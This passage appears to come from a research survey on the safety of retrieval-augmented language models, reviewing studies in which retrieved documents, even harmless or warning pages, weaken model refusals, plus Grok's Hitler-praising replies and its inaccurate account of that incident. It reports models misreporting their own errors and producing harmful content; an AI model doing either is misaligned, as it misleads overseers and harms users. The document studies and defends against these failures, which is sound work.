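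NewsGuard's later work with NPR narrows the disagreement. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a July 2026 test of six chatbots with web access. The researchers asked each chatbot a neutral question and a leading question about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or by groups aligned with them. On average, the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analyzed it accurately and reached the right conclusion.

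The remaining quarter, which includes muddled answers as well as complete failures, is close to NewsGuard's 28%. Most of the gap between these figures and the 5% probably comes from which questions the researchers asked and whether they counted a partly correct answer as a failure. None of the tests measures how often ordinary users see false stories, because none used a sample of ordinary questions. Google made a similar objection to NPR, calling the test questions "rare."

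The chatbots mostly handled well-covered events correctly. When the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise. Meta AI did worse with a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The claim came from a video impersonating the magazine, and pro-Russian sites had spread the video. Meta AI's reply included a statement that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph.

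The summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. They also failed to challenge the false story more often than ordinary pages of links, which counted as failing only if every relevant link repeated the story. Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories they covered, while Google's debunked most of theirs. A page of links can include one good article among bad ones, but a system writing a summary has to choose among its sources or reconcile them.

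A list of known propaganda sites would not catch all of this material. *SWARM* (2026) tested such a list on its collection of 2,183 search results, which people had labeled for Russian propaganda. The list's F1 score was only 0.39 out of 1. It missed 251 documents that supported a propaganda claim, and 69% of those were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organizations or fact-checkers. Studies that count links to known propaganda sites, such as those by Alyukov and colleagues and by NPR, will therefore miss some of the influence they are meant to measure.

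Publishing a correction helps fill a data void, but it doesn't always fix a model's answer. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it published articles about those claims.

### Posts that set the tone

Retrieved text can influence how a model writes as well as what it claims. Grok's praise of Hitler on July 8, 2025, is the clearest example. On X, Grok replies to posts in a conversation, and those posts serve as the documents in r = G(instruction, documents, question). As described in the previous section, an outdated instruction had the model match their tone. Grok therefore used the posts as examples of how to write, whereas a careful reader would have treated them as evidence of what the people who posted them believed.

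xAI traced the fault to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot," according to the copy of its statement in *Groks instructies*. "Upstream" means that the fault was in software that runs before the bot writes anything. The company removed the old code, reorganized the whole system and promised to publish the new system prompt. These steps changed how Grok uses extremist posts but did not remove the posts from X.

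Checking for false claims would not have been enough to prevent this. An abusive reply can accurately reflect an abusive thread, and an insult often makes no factual claim to check. Filtering the incoming posts would be more useful, but it would also block users who quote a hateful post to criticize it.

Grok's explanation of the incident was unreliable. According to PolitiFact, it described Grok's posts as "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration," but xAI later said that the model was not the cause. Grok had generated the explanation in the same way as any other reply, so an investigator would need a record of the actual instruction and posts.

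### Misreporting a sound document

A reply can be wrong even if the search finds an accurate page. Suppose a hospital's page reads, "If you have missed more than two days, ask your doctor before restarting." The model might turn this into "If you have missed more than two days, restart and tell your doctor." Almost all the words match those on the page, and the patient has good reason to trust a reply that links to a hospital.

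HalluHard measures this problem separately from invented sources. These are the results for its questions about research papers:

| Model | Source missing or wrongly described | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

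Search nearly eliminated bad references, but about half of GPT-5.2-thinking's claims still went beyond their sources or contradicted them. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a set of test questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge." The reference was correct, but the cited paper emphasizes that the answers should not change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper was real would have missed the error.

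Some of these failures have causes other than misreading. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which could not be opened from the search results, so the models may have filled in details of papers they had not read. This also makes the comparison less fair, because GPT-5.2-thinking cited more research papers, while Claude Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedias, which are easier to open. The automated judge is also imperfect, and agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of these decisions.

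A cleaner test gives the model the document directly. Vectara, which sells RAG software, runs a public leaderboard that ranks models by how consistent their writing is with the text they receive. The company has introduced a larger, harder set of documents to challenge models such as GPT-5. Fan and colleagues argue that tests like this partly measure how well a model follows an instruction to use only the supplied text. That objection is fair if the aim is to study what a model knows, but following that instruction is a large part of a RAG system's job, so the combined result is still useful.

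### Private documents

A document can also be accurate, relevant and faithfully reported but still harmful to reveal. Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant why a colleague has been away. The best match might be a medical note in the personnel files. If the assistant searches with an account that can open every file, the note goes into the prompt and the reply may include the diagnosis.

The dependable way to keep medical information private is to check permissions during retrieval, so that the system searches only the documents the user is allowed to open. The model can't reveal a note that isn't in its prompt, unless it learned the contents in training or from earlier in the conversation. Instructing the model to keep medical information private only makes disclosure less likely. Checking the finished reply is also unreliable, because "She's recovering from surgery" contains no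 name or number for a filter to match.

For this to work, every passage has to carry the permissions of its source document, and the system has to update them when somebody changes jobs or a file becomes confidential. If the system saves replies for reuse, it also has to check who may see each one, or an answer written for a manager could reach the whole staff.

The order of ranking and permission checks also affects the reply. If the system picks the top five passages first and then removes four that the employee may not see, the model has only one left and may fill the gaps with what it learned in training. Checking permissions before ranking lets the system pick five passages that the employee may see.

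## Harmful answers from harmless documents

In several experiments, language models that refused nearly all harmful requests became less safe when paired with a corpus free of false, private or abusive documents. The combined systems answered requests that the same models refused when they had no documents.

The users in these experiments ask outright for something the system should not provide, such as help with a crime, whereas the heart patient asks in good faith.

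### Eleven models with and without Wikipedia

In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 language models. The questions came from nine existing test sets and covered 16 kinds of risk, from malware to unlicensed legal advice. In one condition, they told the models to use only their own knowledge. In another, they told the models to use only five passages from English Wikipedia, which were included in the prompt. Allowing both sources, in a third condition, made almost no difference.

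The search used BM25, a standard formula that scores passages by the words they share with the question. The safety judge, Meta's Llama Guard 2, labeled each reply as safe or unsafe.

Eight of the 11 models gave far more unsafe replies with the documents than without them. For Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, the share of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. It gave unsafe replies in only 7 of the 16 risk categories without the documents, but in all 16 with them.

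The obvious explanation is that Wikipedia contains some harmful answers. To check this, An and colleagues had two models look for such answers in the passages, and counted a passage as unsafe only if both flagged it. By this measure, 94.7% of the sets of five passages were safe. Most of the others were about malware. The overall rate for Llama-3-8B combines the two groups:

P(unsafe reply) = 0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

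Unsafe passages made an unsafe reply four times as likely, but they were too rare to account for much of the unsafe replies' total. Safe passages preceded 81.8% of the unsafe replies. The formula predicts that replacing every unsafe set of passages with a safe one would lower the rate of unsafe replies for the company in the example only from 9.2% to 7.9%.

These are the rates of unsafe replies for some of the other models:

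| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

The last three are the exceptions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at about 1% overall. Zephyr, a version of another model without its safety training, was already so unsafe that the documents made little difference.

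Gemma-7B looks safe in the table because it often fails to find answers in the passages it is given, and the safety score doesn't distinguish this from finding a harmful answer and declining to give it. When An and colleagues gave the models harmless questions along with passages that contained the answers, Gemma answered only 42.5% correctly, while every other model answered at least 63.6% correctly. Gemma refused 22.2% of the questions, often because it wrongly concluded that the passages were irrelevant.

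The weakest part of the study is the label "safe documents." A passage counted as unsafe only if both judges flagged it, and the researchers then reviewed the flagged passages and removed false alarms. Both steps made it more likely that a harmful passage ended up in the safe group. But such mistakes could explain the whole effect in Llama-3-8B only if about 24% of the supposedly safe sets contained harmful answers, assuming these had the same influence as the ones the judges caught. An error that large is unlikely, since the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that the method worked well.

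### From a safe page to an unsafe reply

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe replies that followed safe passages and noticed two patterns. In the first, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it turned a passage about why people deny climate change and how to answer them into a misleading speech in favor of denial. Similarly, a model could use a hospital's page on why heart patients stop taking their pills to write a leaflet with arguments for stopping.

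In the second pattern, the harmful material came from the model's own knowledge. Llama-3-8B refused to give advice on escaping the police when it had no documents. Given five harmless passages, it wrote a guide and cited them as its basis. Only one suggestion came from a passage, which described how police track cars by GPS. The model recommended GPS trackers as a way to escape, which makes no sense. The rest of its advice was more practical and appeared in none of the passages.

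Llama-3-8B's harmful answers are surprising when its documents were harmless, because it usually answered only from the documents it was given. When An and colleagues gave it harmless questions with irrelevant passages, it answered only 0.3% of the questions correctly, so it was hardly using information from its training.

An and colleagues suspect that safety training is the cause. Developers mostly teach models to refuse requests that come without documents, while a RAG prompt gives the model documents to summarize, a task it has seldom had to refuse. A relevant passage may also make the topic seem acceptable. They did not test this explanation, but it fits how generation works, since the passages change the text that every token depends on. Even one passage changed the models' behavior, and more passages tended to make it worse.

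### The topic or the answer?

In that experiment, the search engine chose the passages, so some were close to a harmful answer and others had little to do with the question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, removed the search engine and chose the documents themselves. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read Wikipedia articles and write harmful questions that the articles could answer. They then gave 346 of these questions to five open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, under four conditions:

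- no documents
- one article that contains at least part of the answer
- two or three articles on the same topic that do not contain the answer
- up to three articles on unrelated, harmless topics, such as arboretums

Three safety judges labeled the replies, and a reply counted as harmful if at least two of them flagged it. For every model, the harm rate was highest when the article contained the answer and lowest when it was unrelated. A long prompt is therefore not enough to weaken a model's refusals.

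Articles on the same topic had a mixed effect. The harm rates of Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B returned to roughly the level without documents, or fell below it. Phi-4's rate was slightly higher than without documents but still very low. Only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly more harmful. In one case, it generated a statement that the documents lacked the information, followed by a list of dangerous steps. With unrelated articles, it generated only the statement.

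Indira Saravanan and Fraser also measured how often a reply contained the specific harmful information that the question asked for.

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | Same topic, no answer | Unrelated articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
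| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These figures are higher than the harm rates, partly because the judges passed some replies that presented the information as history or education. The low rates in the last column are weak evidence of a model's safeguards, because models given unrelated articles often declined when they could not find the information, as Gemma-7B had done in the earlier study. Ministral gave the harmful information in fewer than 1% of cases when the article was unrelated, but in more than 90% when the article contained it.

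The two studies asked different kinds of questions, which may explain why they seem to disagree about harmless documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser asked for particular facts and left out writing tasks and professional advice. If an article doesn't contain the fact and the model never learned it, the model has nothing harmful to reveal. An and colleagues included tasks such as writing a misleading speech, which a model can complete using almost any relevant page and its general knowledge. The later study also checked more strictly that the articles on the same topic did not answer the question, and used different models and judges.

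Harmless documents make some language models less safe on some requests, but the claim that they do so in general is too strong. The evidence better supports the conclusion that a safety test without documents does not show how a model will behave with them. Of the five models, Qwen was the third safest without documents but the least safe when given either an article containing the answer or articles on the same topic.

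The later study also casts doubt on whether a corpus of reputable documents is safe. Wikipedia is as respectable as most company document collections, yet Claude found 987 harmful questions that its articles could answer. A reviewer reading those articles one at a time might see nothing wrong with a history of a weapon or a famous fraud.

### Pages that argue against the request

Even if neutral documents can weaken a refusal, a page that warns against the harmful act might strengthen it. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested this with 1,405 real web pages on the topics of 320 harmful requests. GPT-4 rated each page from 1 (opposes the request) to 5 (provides what was requested). Eight open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then answered the requests with and without the pages, and GPT-4o scored their replies from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

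The average score was 1.80 without a page, 2.25 with a page that opposed the request, and 2.91 with a page that provided the harmful content. The paper's headline figure, that warning pages raise harmful compliance by 25%, is the increase from 1.80 to 2.25 as a percentage of 1.80. It does not mean that the models complied with 25% more requests. A full refusal scores 1, not 0, and measured from there the same increase is 56%. The difference of 0.45 points is easier to interpret because it does not depend on where the scale starts.

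The increase was statistically reliable for five of the eight models, and Gemma-3-12B's score fell slightly. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B was asked to add a false accusation of genocide against Ukraine to an encyclopedia article. It refused when given no page, but when given a fact-check debunking the accusation, it wrote the false passage and added citations that were not in the fact-check.

Nawal and colleagues call this the Safe Source Paradox. They argue that a warning page activates what the model already knows about the harmful topic by discussing it. In the cases they examined from two Qwen models, about 90% of the three-word sequences in the replies did not appear on the page. A paraphrase would contain many new sequences too, so this figure alone is weak evidence. But the pages scored about 2 on the harm scale, while the replies scored more than 4.

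### Fetching a page and inserting it

A model can also fetch a page itself with a tool, instead of having the software insert the text into the prompt. The model writes a short command containing the page's address, the software opens the page and adds the text to the conversation, and the model continues from there.

Nawal and colleagues used the same stored copy of each page for both methods. They also tried fetching the page in response to a harmless first message and sending the harmful request afterwards. These are the average scores for all kinds of relevant pages:

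| Condition | Average score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Page inserted into the prompt | 2.47 |
| Page fetched after the harmful request | 2.66 |
| Page fetched before the harmful request | 2.44 |

Most of the increase occurred regardless of how the page reached the model, but fetching it after the request added about 0.2 points. Nawal and colleagues attribute this further increase to "commitment bias", meaning that the model is less likely to refuse once it has opened the page to carry out the request. In a follow-up test, they put a harmless greeting before the usual fetch-and-answer request. This gave only about a third of the benefit of fetching the page early, so an extra turn of conversation does not explain most of the difference.

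### Could the wording explain it?

Adding a relevant page also changed the wording of the prompt. Without a page, the model received only the request. In every condition with a relevant page, the prompt also included an instruction to respond "based on" the page's content. That phrase might make a harmful request look like a reading exercise.

When the prompt used the same wording with an irrelevant page, the average score was 1.72, slightly below the score with no page, which suggests that the wording is not enough by itself. But an irrelevant page also gives the model an easy reason to decline, as it did in the study by Indira Saravanan and Fraser. The wording could have made the models more compliant while the missing information made them less so.

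The second result is more convincing. Nawal and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the words about the harmful topic in the warning pages with neutral terms, while keeping the warnings. They then measured how likely two Qwen models were to open with a refusal.

| Condition | Qwen-2.5-7B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| No page | 83% | 92% |
| Warning page | 18% | 30% |
| Warning page without the topic words | 65% | 81% |

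The request had the same wording with both versions of the page, so the topic words must account for much of the difference between them. However, Nawal and colleagues say the test covered 50 requests per model, from a sample of 100, for which the warning page had raised the harm score, but elsewhere they count only 26 and 28 such requests in those samples. Either way, they chose requests that the page was known to affect, so the table probably exaggerates the usual size of the effect.

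No condition combined a relevant page with the bare request, so the experiment can't fully separate the two influences. The phrase may contribute to the effect, perhaps only when the page is relevant. The study by An and colleagues is less open to this objection because its prompts were nearly identical except for the documents and the source the model was told to use.

For a company with a working RAG system, the cause matters mainly because it determines the remedy. The system's prompts usually contain both a relevant document and an instruction to answer from it. Rewriting the instruction would be easy, but removing relevant documents would defeat the purpose of the system.

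### Agents that decide when to search

In the experiments described so far, the researchers or the software decided which documents the model saw. An agent can choose whether to search and what to search for. Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, built agents from five small models and gave them access to Wikipedia or the web. On one harm test, Gemma3-4B refused 88% of requests without search, 63% with Wikipedia, and 57% or 61% with web search, depending on the software.

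Yu and colleagues also compared the agents with uncensored versions of the same models, which had their refusals disabled. Their summary states that agents with search often behave more unsafely than the uncensored models without it. This is true of some bias scores, but on the harm tests only the Mistral agent was less safe, by a small margin. The other agents became less safe with search but remained much safer than the uncensored models.

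In a test with Llama 3.2, a single retrieved document caused most of the decline in safety, and additional documents made only a small difference. Even when an improved search found the right documents about three times as often, the agent did not return to the model's original level of safety. On 250 harmless prompts, search had no significant effect on safety.

The team then added instructions to consider ethical and legal problems before searching and to check the answer afterwards. On the harder test, where 5 is the safest score, web search had lowered Llama's score from 4.71 to 4.18, and the added instructions raised it to 4.67. Mistral's score had fallen from 4.16 to 3.32 and recovered only to 3.70. Yu and colleagues suggest that instructions to search and summarize compete with the model's safety training. Their agents had such instructions and the models without search did not, so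 the wording of the prompts may explain part of their result too.

A similar problem can occur with an agent's own notes. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes agents that store lessons from earlier tasks and retrieve them later. Some of these notes were harmless alone but led to unsafe actions in a sensitive setting, for example when an agent retrieved a note about lighting something during a household task. This resembles context-dependent harm, except that the text goes to the model instead of the user.

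### Filters around the model

If the danger comes from combining a request with a document, a filter that checks only the document will miss much of it. Nawal and colleagues ran their web pages through Llama Guard 3, a later version of Meta's safety judge. It flagged 18.8% of the pages that opposed the request and 39.4% of those that provided the harmful content. Most of the opposing pages were harmless, so passing them was not an error.

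Changing the form of the document had limited benefits. For six of the models, fetched pages raised the average harm score by 0.92 points. Replacing each page with a summary still left an increase of 0.58 points, because a good summary keeps the topic. Using only the most relevant passages left an increase of 0.88 points.

Checking the finished reply worked much better. It cut the share of replies that scored 3 or more from 46.4% to 5.1%. Among replies written without a page and filtered the same way, the share was 3.6%. But the false-positive rate was 21% to 25%, compared with 7% to 9% without a page.

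The simplest check, running Llama Guard 3 on the user's request alone, was also the most effective. It flagged 97.1% of the harmful requests, so it would have blocked nearly all of them before retrieval began. When Llama Guard 3 was also given the page, it flagged only 86.1%. It flagged none of the 488 harmless requests, with or without a page. The harmful requests came from a public test set and stated their purpose openly, so the filter would probably catch a smaller share of real ones.

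Nawal and colleagues also replaced the harmful requests with a neutral instruction to summarize the page, and the combined check then flagged 35.0% of the pairs. They treat this as a weakness, but summarizing a page of safety advice is a reasonable request that a filter should allow.

Fetching the page before the harmful request lowered the average score from 2.66 to 2.44. Unexpectedly, fetching the page first also raised the average accuracy of seven models on harmless trivia questions from 68.5% to 85.0%. But this works only if the system knows which page to open before it has the question, as when a user uploads a document.

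### Training a model to search safely

Another approach is to change the model. In *SafeSearch*, Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) first measured how different kinds of search affect harm. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen-2.5-7B gave harmful replies 16.2% of the time without search, 29.1% when it could choose whether to search, and 44.3% when the software always added documents. Training it only to answer factual questions correctly raised the 29.1% rate to 32.4%, and the model also searched more often.

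On plain harmful requests, replies were most often harmful when the model had sent an unsafe search query. This doesn't prove that the query caused the harm, because a model that tends to help with crimes is likely both to search for them and to answer. Blocking unsafe queries reduced the rate of harmful replies only from 32.4% to 30.5%. Removing unsafe documents instead reduced it to 31.7%, a small improvement like the one the arithmetic for Llama-3-8B predicts.

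Zhan and colleagues therefore trained the model on a mixture of factual questions and harmful requests. For a harmful request, apart from a penalty for bad formatting, the reward was:

R = 0.5 × [F + 0.01 × (v₁ + 0.9v₂ + 0.81v₃)]

F, the score for the final reply, is −1.5 if the reply is unsafe and between 1 and 4 if it is safe, depending on how helpful it is. Each v, the score for one of up to three search queries, is +1 if the query is safe and −3.5 if it is unsafe. A safe reply with a helpfulness of 3, after one safe search, gets 0.5 × (3 + 0.01) = 1.505. An unsafe reply after one unsafe search gets 0.5 × (−1.5 − 0.035), or about −0.77.

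The query scores hardly change the total, but training applies each one where the model finishes writing that query. This gives the model a direct signal about the search as well as the reply. When trained without the query scores, the model still gave harmful replies to 8.9% of the requests in the first test set, compared with 2.2% when trained with them.

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, judged the replies during both training and testing. A model can learn to satisfy one particular judge, so Zhan and colleagues repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. "Before" means after training on factual questions only.

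| Test set | Before, GPT-OSS-20B | After, GPT-OSS-20B | Before, Claude Sonnet 4 | After, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming Resistance Benchmark | 32.4% | 2.2% | 34.5% | 7.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 36.3% | 0.2% | 40.6% | 5.9% |
| WildTeaming | 87.3% | 1.9% | 91.5% | 15.7% |

Both judges found a large improvement, but on WildTeaming, a set of requests disguised to get past safeguards, Claude counted about eight times as many remaining harmful replies as the other judge did. The harmful requests used in training came from the same collection, so WildTeaming should have been the easiest set to improve on.

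The model also became safer by searching less. On the first test set, it searched in response to 21.8% of harmful requests, down from 72.8%. Its accuracy on factual questions stayed about the same, but it refused 12.1% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 1.0%. A smaller, 3-billion-parameter model improved much less and still gave harmful replies to 48.9% of the WildTeaming requests, even when scored by the judge used to train it.

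### When safety judges disagree

All of these results depend on models that label other models' replies. Zhan and colleagues compared three such models with human labels on 192 replies. Claude Sonnet 4 matched the human labels 94.3% of the time, GPT-OSS-20B 89.1% and Llama Guard 4 78.1%.

An and colleagues report that Llama Guard 2 agreed with another judge 85% of the time and consider this a sign of good accuracy. It may be less impressive than it sounds. If most replies are safe, two judges will often agree by chance. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

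κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two judges who each flagged 17% of the replies at random would still agree on about 71.8% of them (0.17² + 0.83²). An observed agreement of 85% therefore gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.718) / (1 − 0.718), or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser found kappas of 0.47, 0.48 and 0.66 between their three judges. The judges disagreed partly because they were built to detect different things. Google's ShieldGemma flagged only 0.2% of the replies about fraud, while WildGuard flagged 16.2%. ShieldGemma's four policies cover dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content, but not fraud specifically. The judges still agreed on the general pattern across the four conditions.

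A judge's mistakes matter less in a comparison of two conditions if it makes the same mistakes in both, but here it may not. A long summary of a sensitive topic is harder to classify than a short refusal. Llama Guard 3's false-positive rate was about three times as high for replies written with a fetched page as for those written without one. If Llama Guard 2 had a similar tendency, some of the increase that An and colleagues measured would come from harmless summaries. This probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since Nawal and colleagues also found one using GPT-4o as the judge, which agreed fairly well with human annotators (κ = 0.74).

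### Older and smaller models

Most of the models in these studies are small, and many are old. Larger models often did better, but not consistently. Warning pages raised the harm score of Qwen-2.5-14B by 0.97 points and that of Qwen-2.5-32B by only 0.18. In the tests by Zhan and colleagues, giving Qwen-2.5-14B the ability to search hardly changed its harm rate. However, GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, which are much larger, became less safe when given harmless Wikipedia passages.

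Nawal and colleagues also tested six closed models from several companies. Warning pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.61. The researchers excluded requests for copyrighted text from these averages because the warning pages for them are usually about copyright enforcement, not the requested work. On those requests, warning pages made four of the six models much safer. Fetching the page before the request made five of the six closed models safer, but it made DeepSeek-V3 more harmful.

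None of these studies tested a frontier model released in 2026, so their percentages do not estimate how current assistants behave. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results show that even a model with safety training from 2024 can refuse nearly as often with documents as without them. Indira Saravanan and Fraser did not test commercial models because sending them the harmful questions would have broken the companies' terms of service. They have asked researchers with internal access to run the test and publish the results.

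## Checking a system before release

Before release, an auditor can read all of a response pool or closed corpus, but has to sample the replies that a language model writes. Reading everything is practical only for small pools, and it doesn't show the auditor the conversations in which the replies will appear.

### The cost of reading a pool

If a company has a pool of 50,000 replies and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each, the review takes about 278 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work. Many companies could afford that, and could also pay a second reviewer to catch the first one's mistakes.

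Iruda's pool had about 100 million messages. Even at 5 seconds each, reading them would take about 139,000 hours, or 67 years for one person working 40 hours a week. With a pool of this size, a classifier has to check most of the messages.

If 0.1% of the 100 million lines are harmful, the pool contains 100,000 harmful lines, and a classifier that catches 90% of them leaves 10,000. That rate is optimistic for anything except profanity. Amazon's best filters for the 2017 Alexa Prize caught 90% of profane replies but only 40% of insults. A classifier that caught 40% of the harmful lines would leave 60,000.

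The remaining harmful lines are hard to find. With 10,000 of them left, about 1 line in 10,000 is harmful, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 random lines has a 90% chance of seeing none. Users may see harmful lines more often, because a ranker doesn't pick lines at random. A harmful line that fits a common message could come up every day.

If the pool is very large, the developer can make the classifier stricter and still have enough harmless lines. If the classifier wrongly removed 1% of about 100 million harmless lines, about 99 million would remain.

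### Checking replies against conversations

A reply such as "Good for you, keep it up!" is harmful only in some conversations, so the reviewer has to judge the conversation and the reply as a pair. If conversations fall into 1,000 kinds of situation, 50,000 replies make 50 million pairs. At 20 seconds per pair, one person working full time would need about 134 years to check them.

A reviewer can check fewer pairs of situation and reply, because the ranker would never select most of them. The reviewer could write one example of each situation, run the system on it and read the ten highest-scoring replies. For 1,000 situations, that is 10,000 pairs, or about 56 hours of work, and it would probably find more context-dependent harm than reading the whole pool. But the result holds only for the ranker and pool tested, and it assumes that one example represents every conversation of its kind.

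Software could check more pairs if it could recognize this kind of harm. DiaSafety, the collection of message-and-reply pairs by Sun and colleagues, tests that ability. It has five categories, and the team trained detectors for them with and without the user's message. These are the detectors' F1 scores, out of 100:

| Category | What the reply does | Reply alone | Message and reply |
|---|---|---|---|
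| Offending User | Insults or mocks the user | 63.0 | 85.2 |
| Risk Ignorance | Overlooks or worsens a danger to the user's health | 59.2 | 77.2 |
| Unauthorized Expertise | Gives medical advice without the qualifications | 90.9 | 94.5 |
| Toxicity Agreement | Agrees with something hateful or violent | 80.9 | 94.5 |
| Biased Opinion | Expresses prejudice about a group | 48.6 | 66.0 |

Giving the detector the user's message along with the reply helped in every category, but least with medical advice, which a detector can often recognize from the reply's vocabulary. Congratulating the heart patient would count as Risk Ignorance, one of the harder categories. People also found it hard to judge, with a kappa of only 0.24 for their agreement.

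The two scores of 94.5 may overstate detector performance. Sun and colleagues used other classifiers, which detected agreement or medical advice, to help label the data for those categories, so a detector could score well partly by matching those classifiers' output. However, people who checked 200 labels found that more than 92% were correct.

Existing tools did much worse. Given only the reply, Detoxify, the classifier that Viola used, caught 5.3% of the harmful replies, and Perspective API, a free toxicity checker, caught 6.3%. The test put Detoxify at a disadvantage because the team had already used it to remove openly offensive replies from the collection. When the tools were also given the user's message, they caught about 60% of the harmful replies but wrongly flagged at least 40% of the safe ones, probably because of offensive words in the message.

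The team's own detector caught 85.8% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagged 14.1% of the safe ones. That is a large improvement, but not accurate enough to rid a pool of harmful replies. If 1% of the 50 million pairs were harmful and the detector had the same error rates on them, it would miss about 71,000 harmful pairs and flag about 7 million harmless ones.

Sun and colleagues also used the detector to test three families of generative chatbots, with ten replies to each message. Detoxify first checked whether each reply was offensive by itself. These are the shares of unsafe replies from one version of each chatbot:

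| Category | Blenderbot, medium | Plato-2, large | DialoGPT, large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offending User | 4.5% | 9.2% | 19.0% |
| Risk Ignorance | 9.2% | 10.9% | 40.3% |
| Unauthorized Expertise | 14.7% | 45.7% | 35.2% |
| Toxicity Agreement | 45.0% | 14.8% | 35.9% |
| Biased Opinion | 5.4% | 18.4% | 34.2% |
| Offensive by itself | 3.7% | 18.3% | 6.7% |

The messages came from material collected to provoke unsafe replies, so these rates don't describe everyday use. But they show how misleading it can be to check a reply without its context. When judged that way, DialoGPT looks much safer than Plato-2, but it did worse in four of the five categories that depend on context. Blenderbot did best overall but often agreed with hateful messages, which Sun and colleagues suspect is a side effect of training it to show empathy. Larger versions of the chatbots were not safer.

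### When the conversation leaves out the danger

Those chatbots are now obsolete, but checks on newer models have a related weakness. In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money that almost anyone might ask. People with professional experience in health care or finance wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability. OpenAI's o3 model then rated each reply's safety from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one.

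When scored without a user profile, the replies got about 5, or "safe." The same replies scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe," for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability.

The models did not have the profiles, so they could not adapt their advice to the user. The researchers repeated the test, adding up to five facts about the user to the question. The score for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point lower than the score from a judge without the profile.

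The exact size of the gap is uncertain because Kempermann and colleagues did not compare o3's ratings with those of human experts, and o3 may rate any advice lower when given details of a user's poverty and illness. But the gap was in the same direction for all three models and both subjects.

This makes the problem harder than DiaSafety suggests. A careful reviewer can see the danger to the heart patient because the patient mentions the pills. If a patient writes only "I feel great, so I'm going for a long run", the reviewer has no way to notice the danger. Accounting for just three kinds of user in the earlier calculation turns 50 million pairs into 150 million combinations.

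### What a clean sample proves

A generative system's developer has to test by running conversations and checking the replies. Suppose the developer runs n independent trials and finds no harmful reply. If the true rate of harmful replies is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

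After 3,000 trials with no harmful reply, the upper bound on the rate of harmful replies is about 0.1%. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't rule out 0.1%. At a million conversations a day, that rate would mean 1,000 with a harmful reply. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the rate by volume, but treats the result as a first approximation because real failures are not always independent.

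Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how often a model with a given rate of harmful replies would pass a test without producing one:

| True rate of harmful replies | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful replies to them, that is good evidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100, but a model that fails once in 1,000 replies would still pass more often than not. Kaur concludes that such tests are useful for detecting common harms but far too small to detect rare ones.

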